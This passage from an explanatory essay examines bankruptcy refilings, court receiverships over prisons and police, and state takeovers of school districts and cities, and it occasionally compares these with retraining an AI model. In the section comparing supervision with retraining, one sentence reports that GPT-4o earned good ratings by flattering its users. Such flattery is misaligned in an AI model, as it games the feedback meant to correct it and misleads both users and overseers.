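Then war with Iran drove up the price of jet fuel, which cost Spirit nearly $100 million extra in March and April. The Trump administration considered a rescue but dropped it after some creditors and Republicans objected. Spirit stopped flying at about 3 a.m. on 2 May 2026, when all its planes were on the ground. WTOP News' *Spirit Airlines has stopped flying. Here’s what happens next* (2026) reports that Judge Sean Lane approved a plan on 5 May to sell the airline's remaining assets. Of its 114 planes,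 66 were leased and another 20 were already due to be sold.

Fuel prices rose about six months after Spirit's second filing, so the fuel shock can explain why the second reorganization ended in liquidation but not why Spirit needed it. Spirit had lost more than $2.5 billion since the pandemic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Spirit Airlines goes out of business after 34 years, ending operations immediately* (2026). Reducing its debt did not help it compete with larger airlines that also sold cheap tickets. Harsher cuts in the first bankruptcy might have saved Spirit, or only shown sooner that it was not viable.

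Airlines have a poor record in Chapter 11. Baird and Rasmussen wrote in 2006 that Continental was the only airline from before deregulation in 1978 to have reorganized successfully, and that it needed two attempts. But Delta left bankruptcy in 2007 and has not returned, so being an airline did not by itself make Spirit's relapse inevitable.

### When a second filing makes sense

A reorganization can be the right decision even if the company later goes bankrupt again. Suppose liquidating a company now would bring in 40. If it reorganizes and recovers, the business will be worth 100, and if it fails again, only 30 will be left for the creditors. With a 40 percent chance of recovery, reorganizing has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58. That is better for the creditors than liquidating, even though the company will probably fail, and it remains better whenever the chance of recovery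 is above one in seven. A strict reading of the feasibility test would forbid the reorganization, because another failure is likely.

A second filing can then be an orderly way to accept that the business isn't viable. Spirit still closed suddenly after its second filing, but the court supervised the sale of its planes, and a reserve fund was available to refund customers who had bought tickets directly from the airline.

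A quick reorganization can be cheaper overall even if it carries a higher risk of relapse, an argument Altman attributes to the law professors Kenneth Ayotte and David Skeel. Suppose a quick case costs 2 percent of the company's value and leaves a 30 percent chance of refiling, while a thorough one costs 6 percent and leaves a 5 percent chance. The quick case is cheaper if a second bankruptcy costs less than 16 percent of the company's value, which is the extra 4 percent divided by the 25-point difference in risk. Altman puts direct costs at 1 to 6 percent and indirect costs, such as lost sales, at 11 to 17 percent. The total of 12 to 23 percent includes the break-even point, so either approach could be cheaper. Altman doubts, however, that advisers or judges expect a company to refile when they approve its plan.

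An AI developer risks less in this kind of gamble, because a failed attempt at retraining leaves the saved model unchanged. In the example, a company that tries to reorganize and fails has used up 10 of the 40 its creditors could have received at the start.

The people who decide to gamble may not bear all of the loss. Baird and Rasmussen argue that in Delaware's prepackaged cases, the cost fell mainly on professional investors who had bought risky debt, while suppliers usually received full payment. At Spirit, many workers also lost their jobs. The airline had reported more than 11,200 employees in August 2025, and news reports of the closure put the number at about 17,000. The workers were paid for another year or so because Spirit reorganized instead of closing in 2024, but most had no vote on the plan.

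## Court supervision of prisons, police departments and schools

A prison system that treats people badly does not go bankrupt, because the state pays for it and the prisoners can't leave, but in the United States the prisoners can sue. If a court finds that a public institution is violating constitutional rights, it can order changes, appoint someone to check that they are made and, as a last resort, put an outsider in charge of the institution.

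### From a lawsuit to a receiver

Suppose detainees sue a city because guards in its jail beat them. To get more than compensation for individual injuries, they have to show that the beatings are persistent and that the city is responsible for them. If they win at trial, the judge can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. More often the two sides settle and ask the judge to approve a consent decree, a settlement that the court enforces as its own order. The decree might require the city to rewrite its rules on force, install cameras and investigate every serious injury.

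The judge can't inspect the jail every week, so the decree usually provides for a monitor, an expert who visits the jail, reads its records and reports on whether the city is meeting each requirement. If it isn't, the detainees' lawyers can ask the judge to hold the city in contempt, which means finding that it has disobeyed the court. The judge can then impose fines or more detailed orders. Fines are an awkward tool because taxpayers pay them with money that could have gone to the jail.

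A judge who has run out of other options can appoint a receiver. Unlike a monitor, who can report that a jail needs 20 more nurses, a receiver can hire them. In the California case on prison medical care, the court suspended the prison secretary's authority over that care and gave it to a receiver. According to LAO (2023), the California legislature's budget advisers, the receiver can hire and fire medical staff, sign contracts and buy property. The receiver can also ask the court to waive state laws that delay improvements, and the state has to pay the costs.

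Unlike the FDIC with a failed bank, a prison receiver has to improve an institution that stays open and eventually give it back.

### Limits on orders over prisons

In the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, Congress restricted what federal courts can order prisons and jails to do. An order must be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary to correct the violation, and be the least intrusive way of correcting it. A consent decree has to pass the same test. Two years after the court issues an order, officials can ask to end it, and they can ask again a year after each refusal. The judge has to agree unless the order is still needed to correct a current violation.

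Only a panel of three judges can order a state to reduce its number of prisoners, and only after a less intrusive order has failed. The panel must find that crowding is the main cause of the violation and that nothing else will remedy it.

The Act protects elected governments from judges who might run prisons as they saw fit. It also gives judges a reason to try weaker measures before appointing a receiver, and trying them can take many years. In February 2026, a federal judge ordered a receivership for medical care in Arizona's prisons after nearly 15 years of litigation (Riley, 2026, *Federal judge orders takeover of Arizona prison health care system*). The Act does not apply to police departments or schools.

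### Medical care in California's prisons

California prisoners sued over their medical care in April 2001, in a case now called *Plata v. Newsom*. The next year the state agreed to improve care at a few prisons at a time. After three years, no prison had made the improvements, according to Prison Legal News' *Ninth Circuit Rebuffs California’s Attempt to Terminate CDCR Medical Receivership*. Judge Thelton Henderson found in 2005 that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six to seven days. At some prisons, up to 80 percent of registered nurse posts were vacant, and there were almost no computer systems for tracking appointments. Henderson appointed a receiver in February 2006.

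The receiver began with pay. He waived state rules that would have required negotiations with unions and raised medical salaries by between 5 and 64 percent. A doctor's base salary went from $150,000 to as much as $300,000. He also created about 200 senior posts to supervise medical staff, centralized the supply of drugs and replaced paper files with an electronic record that follows prisoners when they move. A new prison hospital complex in Stockton cost about $900 million to build. LAO gives figures for the growth of the service:

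| | 2005–06 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending, in 2022 dollars | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Spending per prisoner | $7,400 | $32,700 |
| Health care posts per 100 prisoners | 3 | 15 |

The pandemic accounted for about $170 million of the increase in spending.

### Whether the care improved

After each death, a committee of doctors, nurses and other staff decides whether better care would have prevented it. *Analysis of 2015 Inmate Death Reviews in the California Correctional Healthcare System* (Imai, 2016) reports that the committee counted 18 definitely preventable deaths in 2006 and none in 2013, 2014 or 2015. Including deaths that were only possibly preventable, the number fell from 66 to 12. The prison population also shrank, but the rate per 100,000 prisoners still fell by about three quarters, from 38.5 to 9.3.

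This is good evidence that care improved, but the committee belonged to the organization it was judging, and deciding what "may" have saved a patient is partly a matter of opinion. There is also no comparison group, because no other state prison system counted preventable deaths. Reduced crowding could also explain some of the improvement. In 2009 a three-judge panel ordered California to reduce crowding from about 188 percent of the prisons' design capacity to 137.5 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in 2011, and the state reached the limit in February 2015, partly by moving responsibility for many offenders to its counties. The receiver then had more money and staff for fewer patients.

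Imai (2025), in *Analysis of 2024 California Correctional Health Care Services Mortality Reviews*, reports that the overall death rate rose from 248 per 100,000 prisoners in 2006 to 443 in 2024. Drug overdoses, mostly involving fentanyl, killed 78 people in 2024, compared with 15 in 2012. The prisoners were also older, and homicides reached their highest rate since the receivership began. Death rates in other states' prisons rose by a similar amount up to 2023, so the increase isn't evidence that the receiver failed, but it shows that much of a prisoner's risk of dying is outside a medical receiver's control. The reviewers now use different categories, so the 2024 count of preventable deaths can't be compared with those from recent years.

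Preventing suicides is partly the responsibility of a different receiver, who oversees mental health care in the same prisons under another lawsuit. Her *Receivers First Quarterly Report* (2026) describes visits to seven prisons.

### Handing the prisons back

In *Order Modifying Receivership Transition Plan*, Henderson (2015) set out how the receiver returns medical care to the state one prison at a time. The state's inspector general rates each prison's care as proficient, adequate or inadequate. The receiver considers that rating along with other data and decides whether the prison is ready. If it is, the prison's medical chief starts reporting to the state's prison secretary, but the receiver can take control back if care gets worse. Henderson kept the receiver in office because a monitor would have no power to take control back.

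The arrangement depends on measuring care accurately. In a trial of the method, the inspectors and the court's experts evaluated the same prison without knowing each other's results. Both judged the care inadequate, although their detailed findings differed. The experts still worried that the inspectors read too few patients' files.

Folsom was the first prison returned to the state, in 2015, and 18 more followed by the end of 2018. The returns stopped during the pandemic and resumed in 2022. By June 2026 the state had regained 31 prisons, three of which it has since closed, and the receiver still had three others, according to the *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (Kelso, 2026). J. Clark Kelso has been the receiver since 2008.

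Some prisons returned to the state have since received poor ratings for medical care. Kelso returned the Stockton complex on 3 March 2026. In April, the Office of the Inspector General's *California Health Care Facility Cycle 7 Medical Inspection Report* (2026) rated care there "inadequate" in both parts of its final assessment. The inspection covered the second half of 2024, so care may have improved before the handback. San Quentin, which the state regained in 2017, received the same ratings in the same round of inspections. Care there may have worsened after the state regained control, but inspectors have also changed their methods since then.

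The receivership can't end soon. The Prison Law Office's *Plata v. Newsom*, a summary by the prisoners' lawyers, notes that in October 2026 the receiver still had overall authority for medical care, including statewide functions. After he hands everything over, the state must run the system for a year without losing control of any part of it again. Even if he handed everything over at the end of 2026, the case would last until late 2027, more than 26 years after the prisoners sued.

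### Rikers Island

New York City's main jail complex, on Rikers Island, has gone through every stage of court control short of a full receivership. Detainees sued in 2011 over beatings by guards, and a 2015 consent decree required new rules on the use of force, better investigations and a monitor. Violence and deaths in custody increased under the decree. Sixty-three people died in custody between 2019 and 2024, according to Infobae's *Un proceso judicial de hasta siete años buscará poner fin* (2026).

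In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held New York City in contempt of 18 provisions of her orders. Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers* explains that she then rejected both a proposal for a receiver with "sweeping powers" and the city's proposal to give its own jail commissioner more authority. In May 2025 she decided to appoint a "remediation manager", who reports to the court but is supposed to work with the city's officials. She did not appoint one until 27 January 2026. New England Public Media's *Former Vermont corrections commissioner appointed to oversee Rikers Island jail* (2026) reported that she chose Nicholas Deml and that the monitor had described progress that month as "glacial".

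Deml's powers are close to a receiver's in the areas where the city was in contempt. He can hire, dismiss and move staff, create or abolish posts, change procedures and give orders to the commissioner, who stays in office. The judge estimated that the work could take up to seven years, with authority returning to the city in stages as it meets specific targets.

The first months looked promising, with a new mayor who wanted to close Rikers, a commissioner known as a reformer, and a better working relationship noted by the monitor, Steve Martin. But in September 2026 Martin told the judge that the jail department was "actively engaging in efforts to evade transparency" (Kost, 2026, *NYC jail reform seemed on track*). The department admitted making mistakes. At the end of that month, the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026) found that the constitutional violations persisted and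 might in some cases have worsened. It linked the three most recent deaths to basic failures of supervision, including officers leaving their posts. In December the monitor still warned of an ongoing risk of harm (Lau, 2026, *An 'ongoing risk of harm' on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor*).

Eight months is too short to judge a manager whose term may last seven years. The number of preventable deaths in California's prisons hardly changed in the first three years of receivership. The earlier stages of court supervision can be judged more fairly because they lasted more than ten years, and their rules, reports and contempt findings did not make the jail safe.

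On 20 November, New York City published a plan to close Rikers and move its detainees to other jails (NPR, *New York City unveils a bold plan to move its jails*, 2026). The plan would replace crumbling buildings, but the same department would run the new jails.

### Federal investigations of police departments

Prisoners brought the cases in California and New York. Most police decrees come from suits the federal government brings under a law Congress passed in 1994, after a bystander filmed Los Angeles officers beating Rodney King. The law, now 34 U.S.C. 12601, forbids a "pattern or practice" of police conduct that violates people's rights and lets the Attorney General sue to stop it.

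Justice Department staff interview officers and residents, read files on complaints and the use of force, and publish their findings. If they find a pattern of violations, they usually negotiate a decree with the city and ask a judge to approve it. The department has opened fewer than 100 such investigations, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies.

In 2020 the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer published *Policing the Police*, which compared crime in investigated cities, before and after the investigation began, with crime in similar cities. Homicides and total crime fell after most investigations. But five investigations followed nationally publicized killings or injuries by police, in cities including Baltimore and Chicago, and crime rose sharply after all five. Devi and Fryer estimated that these five investigations caused almost 900 additional homicides and 34,000 additional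 serious crimes over two years.

Devi and Fryer think the main reason is that officers suddenly did less. In Chicago, recorded encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90 percent in the month after the announcement. However, a separate agreement requiring Chicago officers to fill in a longer form after each street stop took effect within weeks of the investigation. Public anger over the original incident could also have changed how officers and residents behaved. Devi and Fryer tried to rule out other explanations, but with only five cities the estimate can't be very firm.

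In *Going Local* (2020), the criminologist Li Sian Goh compared police departments over time and found about 29 percent fewer killings by police where a consent decree came with a court-appointed monitor. Investigations and agreements without court monitoring had no clear effect. This suggests that someone has to keep checking on a department after the investigators leave, although cities that accept a monitor may differ from those that don't.

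The two studies measure different things, and the effects differ in size. In a city where police kill five people a year, a 29 percent reduction would prevent one or two deaths a year. If Devi and Fryer are right, a badly timed investigation can cause far more deaths than that. But their results are not a reason to avoid investigations in general, since crime fell after most of them.

### How long police decrees last

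Oakland, California, agreed to about 50 police reforms in January 2003, after residents accused a group of officers of beating people and planting evidence. The city expected to finish in five years. In 2012 Judge Henderson, who also oversaw the prison case, created the post of compliance director, with some of a receiver's powers over the police department. By 2022 the department had improved enough to begin a one-year trial period before release. Then outside investigators found that it had mishandled misconduct by a sergeant, and the court extended its supervision. The case was still open in 2025, 22 years after the settlement.

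Court supervision was shorter in Los Angeles, where a decree began in 2001, a judge replaced it with a narrower agreement in 2009, and that agreement ended in 2013. A decree doesn't have to make officers less active. Harvard researchers reported in 2009 that Los Angeles officers were making more stops and arrests than before the decree and using serious force less often.

A police decree also depends on who runs the Justice Department. Louisville signed an agreement in December 2024 and Minneapolis in January 2025, after investigations that followed the police killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd. No judge had approved either agreement by the time the Trump administration took office. On 21 May 2025 the department asked to drop both cases, arguing that the decrees would be micromanagement, and it withdrew its findings about six other police agencies. Minneapolis still has to carry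 out a similar agreement with Minnesota's human rights agency. The prisoners in California and New York brought their own cases, so a new president or governor can't end them by withdrawing.

### Schools after release from a court order

The best evidence on what happens after supervision ends comes from schools. From the 1950s, federal courts ordered hundreds of districts to desegregate, often by redrawing attendance zones or busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods. In *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a district could leave supervision if it had obeyed the order in good faith for a reasonable time and had removed the effects of past discrimination as far as practicable.

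Oklahoma City had already gone back to neighbourhood schools for its younger pupils in 1985. Because Black and white families mostly lived in different areas, 33 of the city's 64 elementary schools were expected to be more than 90 percent Black or more than 90 percent non-Black.

Courts released more than 200 medium-sized and large school districts from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. In a 2012 paper, *Brown Fades*, Sean Reardon and colleagues found that segregation in these districts gradually increased after release, compared with districts still under court order. It increased more in the South, in elementary schools and in districts where the order had worked best. The economist Byron Lutz reached a similar result in 2011, and also found that more Black students dropped out after release in districts outside the South.

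The release dates weren't random, and a district planning to drop its bus routes may be more likely to ask for release. But the comparison is much better than any available for prisons, because it covers many districts released at different times. The gradual change is also what one would expect if the orders had been limiting segregation. The orders changed where children went to school but not where families lived, so the original pattern could return once the district stopped working against it.

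### Whether judges can run institutions

Donald Horowitz, a scholar of law and politics, doubted that courts are suited to this work. In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), he argued that a judge hearing a lawsuit sees only one group of people and one right at a time. The plaintiffs may not be typical, the lawyers on both sides choose the evidence, and the judge is rarely an expert on prisons or schools. Courts are also bad at finding out what effects their orders have had, and they don't have to weigh the cost of those orders against other uses of the money.

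California's receivership partly answers the point about information, because the court learns a great deal about the results from inspectors and death reviews. It doesn't answer the point about cost, because spending per prisoner more than quadrupled and nobody in the case had to decide whether some of that money would have saved more lives in public hospitals. The legislature reviews the receiver's budget requests, but he can ask the court to order the state to pay.

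Two law professors, Charles Sabel and William Simon, defended court intervention in *Destabilization Rights* (2004). They agreed that judges are bad at designing institutions in detail, but thought that the more successful courts had stopped trying. Such a court sets goals instead of a long list of rules, and has the institution write its own plan, measure the results and revise the plan when it fails. In their view, a lawsuit is most useful when an institution is failing and ordinary politics won't correct it. Prisoners usually can't vote, for example, and few voters follow what happens in prison clinics. Like a sunset clause, a court's finding makes it impossible to leave things as they are. It also gives people inside the institution who wanted change an argument for it.

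The evidence partly supports each side. In California, an order to follow specific policies failed, while regularly measuring results and returning control on a revocable basis worked better. But the receiver also succeeded by ordinary means, such as paying doctors more, and he needed a court's authority to do it quickly. At Rikers, the decree unsettled the department but led to little useful experimentation. The department went through at least four commissioners, each with a different plan. Judging from these cases, pressure from a court works only if someone inside the institution can act on it.

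The failures don't prove that supervision makes institutions worse, because courts take on those that have already resisted correction for years. So do state governments when they take over school districts and cities under their own laws.

### Supervision compared with retraining

Court supervision is more like retraining an AI model than rolling one back. A monitor repeatedly scores the institution's behaviour, and the institution is supposed to adjust. But a police department can rewrite every required policy without changing how its officers behave, much as GPT-4o earned good ratings by flattering its users.

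Feedback is also far slower than in AI training. California's receivership produced 62 regular reports in its first 20 years. Correction is also indirect, because managers and staff have to act on a report before anything changes, and they can argue with the monitor or hide information.

Unlike a developer with a saved model, a court usually has no earlier version of the institution worth restoring if its efforts fail. California's prisons had never provided adequate medical care, so the receiver had to build a new system. Oklahoma City's school district could return to neighbourhood schools, but doing so brought back much of the segregation that the court had ordered it to end.

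## State takeover of school districts and cities

A state government can take over a failing school district or city without a lawsuit. American local governments exist under state law, so the legislature can decide when to replace their elected leaders with a state-appointed manager. A judge must find a legal violation before appointing a receiver, but a takeover is a political decision. State officials decide when it starts and ends, and local voters lose control of the district or city in the meantime.

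Thirty-five states had laws in 2025 allowing them to take over schools or districts, according to Ballotpedia's *State takeovers of K-12 public school districts*. *Do state takeovers of school districts work?* (Schueler, Lyon and Bleiberg, 2023) counted 139 district takeovers over three decades. State leaders cited money problems in 68 percent of them and poor academic results in 46 percent, often citing both.

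### The steps of a takeover

Texas has an unusually automatic trigger for state takeover. The state education agency grades every school from A to F each year, largely on test results. If a school fails five years in a row, the state education commissioner must close it or replace the elected board of the whole district. Ball (2026) reported in *As the only Texas district to trigger potential state takeover* that two middle schools in Austin received their fifth consecutive F in August.

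This rule is more likely to trigger a takeover in a large district than in a small one. Suppose every school has a 0.5 percent chance of failing five times in a row, independently of the others. A district with 10 schools then has about a 5 percent chance of triggering a takeover. A district with 270 schools, roughly the size of Houston's, has a 74 percent chance, although its schools are no worse.

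In a Texas takeover, the state education commissioner appoints a board of managers and a superintendent, who control the budget, contracts and staff. Houston's voters still elect trustees, but the trustees have no power. Massachusetts gives a single receiver all the authority of the superintendent and the elected school committee. The receiver can also change the union contract, make staff reapply for their jobs and lengthen the school day.

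A state usually has to be satisfied that the original problem is gone before it returns a district. In Houston, no school may have failing grades for several years running, according to ABC13 Houston's *Houston ISD's state takeover timeline could face step back* (2026). Elected trustees then return to the board in stages. Some takeovers last much longer than planned. Paterson, New Jersey, spent 30 years under state control, according to Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024).

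### What happens to test scores

Schueler and Bleiberg, in *Evaluating Education Governance*, studied the 35 districts that states took over between 2011 and 2016. They put test scores from different states on a common scale and compared changes in these districts with changes in districts that kept local control. They found no evidence that takeovers improved scores on average. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reports that English scores fell in the first few years, but by the fourth year were back to where they would have been without a takeover. Maths scores showed no clear effect.

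States don't choose districts at random, which could bias this comparison in either direction. Regression to the mean can make a takeover after an unusually bad year look better than it was. A district in long-term decline might have kept falling even without a takeover, which would make the takeover look worse than it was. A later study by Schueler covered 45 takeovers between 2010 and 2018 and also found no long-run improvement, according to a 2026 Chalkbeat newsletter.

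Results varied widely around the average. Scores rose in Camden, New Jersey, and fell in East St. Louis, Illinois. Takeovers did the most harm in districts that had been doing relatively well, and they had worse results in majority-Black districts than in majority-Latino ones. Results varied partly because a takeover only changes who is in charge. In many of the 35 districts, class sizes, spending per pupil and the number of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) changed little.

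Takeovers have done more for districts' finances than for their test scores. Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler (2025) found in *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019* that spending rose by about $2,000 per pupil after five years. Most of the extra money came from the state and paid for staff benefits and old debts, which helps explain why solvency improved and test scores didn't. Majority-Black districts generally did not get the increase.

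### Lawrence, Massachusetts

Lawrence, an industrial city north of Boston, is the best-documented success. In 2011 its school district was among the five lowest-performing in the state, and only about half of its students finished high school in four years. The state put the district into receivership that autumn and in January 2012 appointed Jeffrey Riley, a former Boston principal, to run it.

Schueler, Goodman and Deming (2017), in *Can States Take Over and Turn Around School Districts?*, compared Lawrence with similar Massachusetts districts and estimated gains after two years of about 0.3 standard deviations in maths and 0.1 in English. A gain of 0.3 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Most of the maths gain appears even in a simple comparison of averages. Lawrence's maths average rose by 0.25 standard deviations, from 0.76 below the state's to 0.51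 below, while other low-income districts improved by 0.04. Lawrence's English average barely moved relative to theirs, so the estimated English gain depends on the study's more detailed analysis.

Riley replaced more than a third of the principals in his first year and another fifth in his second. He removed about 8 percent of the teachers, far fewer than the law allowed, and cut $6.6 million from the central office. Good schools got more freedom, and outside organizations took over some of the weakest. The district added at least 200 hours to the school year for most pupils. During holidays, it also ran week-long "Acceleration Academies", where selected teachers taught small groups of struggling pupils. Those pupils gained about twice as much in maths as others and accounted for the entire gain in English. Spending per pupil rose no faster than in the rest of the state, although the district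 received some federal grants and private donations.

Schueler, Nigro and Wang found in *Can States Sustain and Replicate School District Improvement?* that the improvement had largely held as of 2019. The state still controlled Lawrence then, so this is little evidence of what would happen after the state returned control. Schueler and Wang found that more students finished high school, but college enrollment did not rise.

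Massachusetts tried to repeat its success in Lawrence in three other places. It succeeded in a group of schools in Springfield, where an independent board shared authority with the city, but not in Holyoke or Southbridge. CommonWealth Beacon's *State exit from Holyoke puts spotlight on underwhelming takeover record* reports that Holyoke still had some of the lowest scores in the state when officials announced, after nine years of state control, that they would begin returning control. Teacher turnover had risen most in Holyoke and Southbridge, which had trouble finding replacements. Lawrence could recruit from greater Boston and may have replaced weak teachers with better ones. The state used the same law in Lawrence and Holyoke, so the law can't explain their different results.

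### New Orleans

New Orleans changed far more than Lawrence did. Its school district ranked 67th of Louisiana's 68 in 2004–05 and had gone through eight superintendents in seven years, according to Education Next's *Good News for New Orleans*. After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, the state took almost all of the city's schools from the local district and gradually turned them into charter schools.

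*The effects of the New Orleans post-Katrina school reforms* (Harris and Larsen, 2016) estimated that the new system raised test scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations compared with similar pupils elsewhere in Louisiana. *The effects of the New Orleans post-Katrina market-based school reforms* (Harris and Larsen, 2018) found that the share of students graduating from college rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. Any estimate is difficult because the hurricane scattered the city's pupils and some families never returned. Harris and Larsen tested whether population changes and the trauma of the storm had affected the results, and concluded that they had little overall effect. They were less sure about test scores, which schools under pressure can raise by teaching to the test, but teaching to the test would not explain the gains in college graduation.

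The state was able to rebuild the system because the storm had emptied it. Charter organizations ran almost every school under contracts that depended on results, teachers lost tenure and collective bargaining, and families could choose any school. The reforms also attracted extra money. Harris and Larsen warn that other places may not see effects this large. The state returned the schools to the oversight of the locally elected board in 2018, but nearly all of them remained charters.

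### Houston since 2023

Texas first tried to take over Houston's schools in 2019 because Wheatley High School had failed for years. The district sued, and courts blocked the move until early 2023. By the time state-appointed managers took charge that June, Wheatley had earned a passing grade and the district had a B overall. Earlier takeovers had done the most harm in districts that, like Houston, were already doing fairly well.

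The new superintendent, Mike Miles, introduced a standard curriculum, higher pay and more support staff at about 130 schools, and gave those schools less freedom. The district credits his changes with a dramatic improvement. According to figures it gave Fox News for *Texas' largest school district sees test scores soar after state takeover*, the number of schools rated D or F fell from 121 to 18, with none rated F, and the number rated A or B rose from 93 to 197. However, four elementary schools received an F in new ratings in August 2026.

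Houston's test scores have risen, but so have scores elsewhere. In 2026 the share of Houston students passing Algebra I rose five points to 82 percent, compared with six points statewide. The share passing English I rose eight points to 69 percent. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026) notes that the district's high-school results largely mirrored the state's. The district says it has narrowed the gap with the rest of Texas since 2023. A fair estimate of the takeover's effect would have to follow the same pupils over time, because so many have left the district.

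Many experienced teachers left Houston's school district under state takeover, according to a report by University of Houston researchers covered in KEDT's *Houston ISD has seen increased enrollment decline, workforce shifts under state takeover* (2026). The number of first-year teachers rose by nearly 65 percent. The district had about 100 uncertified teachers just before the takeover, a little over 1,000 in its first year and about twice that in its second. A new state law requires districts to stop using uncertified teachers in core classes by autumn 2027, so Houston will have to replace or certify many of them by then.

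Houston had been losing pupils for years, but Dey and Reid (2026), in *Houston ISD's state takeover playbook is costing a fortune*, report that it lost 21,000 after the takeover began, a faster decline than in similar urban districts. It expected to lose about 4,000 in the current school year but lost between 9,000 and 10,000, according to KEDT's *Houston ISD loses roughly 9,000 students, more than twice its projection* (2026). Miles blames low birth rates and reduced immigration, and says nearby districts without a takeover shrank at similar rates. Birth rates and immigration explain part of the decline, but the University of Houston researchers found the largest losses at the schools using his model.

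The enrolment losses threaten the reforms because state funding depends on the number of pupils. Miles's model costs about $2,200 more per pupil at the schools that use it. The district drew nearly $450 million from its reserves in the first two years and laid off about 1,500 central-office staff.

In 2025 the state extended the takeover until 1 June 2027. Besides the rule on failing schools, the district must comply with special-education law, and that condition now looks harder to meet. In May 2026 the district announced plans to concentrate special education in certain "hub" schools, which meant moving hundreds of pupils at short notice. The federal government opened an investigation within days, and the state education agency, which had appointed Miles, wrote that the changes violated students' rights.

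### Detroit's emergency manager and bankruptcy

States can take over cities as well as schools. Michigan's law lets the governor appoint an emergency manager when a review finds that a city has a financial emergency. The manager takes over the powers of the mayor and council and can cut budgets, sell property and change union contracts. Voters rejected an earlier version of the law in a November 2012 referendum. The legislature passed a similar one the next month and attached some spending to it, which under Michigan's constitution protected it from another referendum. However, the new version lets a council remove its manager by a two-thirds vote after 18 months.

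In March 2013 Governor Rick Snyder appointed Kevyn Orr, a bankruptcy lawyer, to run Detroit. The city owed roughly $18 billion, and about 40 percent of its street lights didn't work. On 18 July Orr filed for Chapter 9, the bankruptcy procedure for cities and other local governments.

Like corporate bankruptcy, Chapter 9 pauses debt collection and lets a judge impose a plan on creditors who object. But a city can't shut down and sell its streets to pay its debts, and the Constitution limits a federal court's power over local government. Only the city can file, with its state's permission, and only the city can propose a plan. The judge can't run its services or tell it how to spend its money. This gave Orr unusual power in Detroit, because he both represented the city in court and controlled its government.

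The judge approved Detroit's plan in November 2014, and it took effect on 10 December, almost 17 months after the filing. It removed about $7 billion of debt, most of it owed for retired workers' health care. Most retired civilian workers lost 4.5 percent of their pensions and their future cost-of-living increases. The cuts would have been deeper if foundations, the state and donors had not contributed about $816 million, partly to stop creditors from forcing a sale of the city's art collection. The plan set aside $1.7 billion over ten years for services and for clearing abandoned buildings.

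Orr left when the plan took effect, and elected officials resumed control under a state oversight commission. The commission ended its active supervision in 2018, after the city balanced its budget three years in a row. Detroit has not returned to bankruptcy. The bankruptcy made the city's debts manageable, but it could not bring back the many residents and employers who had left over the previous decades.

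### Flint's change of water source

Flint, a city of about 100,000 people north-west of Detroit, is an example of officials reversing a decision without undoing its effects. State-appointed managers ran the city from December 2011 to April 2015.

For almost 50 years Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. In March 2013 the city council voted to join a new pipeline to the lake that would take several years to build. The emergency managers decided that Flint would use water from the Flint River until the pipeline was finished, and expected this to save about $5 million. The city made the switch on 25 April 2014, under the manager Darnell Earley.

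Many of the pipes connecting Flint's homes to the water mains were made of lead. Detroit had treated its water with orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor that helps form a mineral crust inside the pipes and keeps lead from dissolving. River water was more corrosive, but Flint added no inhibitor. State environmental officials had told the city it could test the water for a year before deciding whether it needed one. Without treatment, the crust broke down and lead entered the water.

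Residents complained within weeks about the colour and smell. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect Flint without a fee, and Earley's successor, Jerry Ambrose, declined. The council voted 7 to 1 in March to go back to Detroit's water. Ambrose called the vote "incomprehensible" because of the cost and overruled it. The next month, the terms of a state loan barred Flint from returning to Detroit's water without the state's permission.

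The evidence on lead came mostly from outside the government. Water from the home of one resident, LeeAnne Walters, contained 104 parts per billion of lead in February 2015 and 397 in March. Federal rules require a water company to act above 15. That September, Virginia Tech researchers who had tested water from more than 250 homes found that one in ten had more than about 25 parts per billion. *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking Water Crisis* (Hanna-Attisha et al., 2016) found that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had risen from 2.4 to 4.9 percent. *Blood Lead Levels of Children in Flint, Michigan* (Gómez et al., 2018) found a smaller rise in the average level, which remained well below that of ten years earlier, though no level of lead is known to be safe for a child.

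Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October 2015, eight days after the governor announced the change and nearly 18 months after the city had left it. Unlike most corrections of institutions, this one restored the earlier input almost exactly, but the pipes had lost their protective crust. The crust took months to re-form, even with extra orthophosphate, and residents needed filters or bottled water. The state did not report lead levels below the federal limit until the second half of 2016.

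Replacing the pipes took much longer. A 2017 court settlement gave the city until early 2020, but the state did not report the work complete until July 2025, after contractors had removed nearly 11,000 lead pipes. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, also infected about 90 people in 2014 and 2015 and killed 12. Many scientists attribute much of the outbreak to the change in the city's water supply. The state and other defendants agreed to pay residents about $626 million, though the payments cannot reverse the effects of lead on children's brains.

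*The Effects of the Flint Water Crisis on the Educational Outcomes of School-Age Children* (Trejo, Yeomans-Maldonado and Jacob, 2024) found that maths scores fell and more pupils needed special education after the crisis. Outcomes differed little between children in homes with lead pipes and those in homes with copper ones, so fear and disruption may have caused part of the harm.

### Whether the state should replace elected officials

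The democratic objection to takeovers is that residents have to live with decisions made by someone they can't vote out. The burden is also uneven, because among districts with similarly low scores, states are more likely to take over those with many Black pupils. In 2013, roughly half of Michigan's Black residents lived in cities under emergency managers. The political scientist Domingo Morel found that majority-Black communities had fewer Black elected officials after a takeover, though Latino representation tended to grow in majority-Latino communities.

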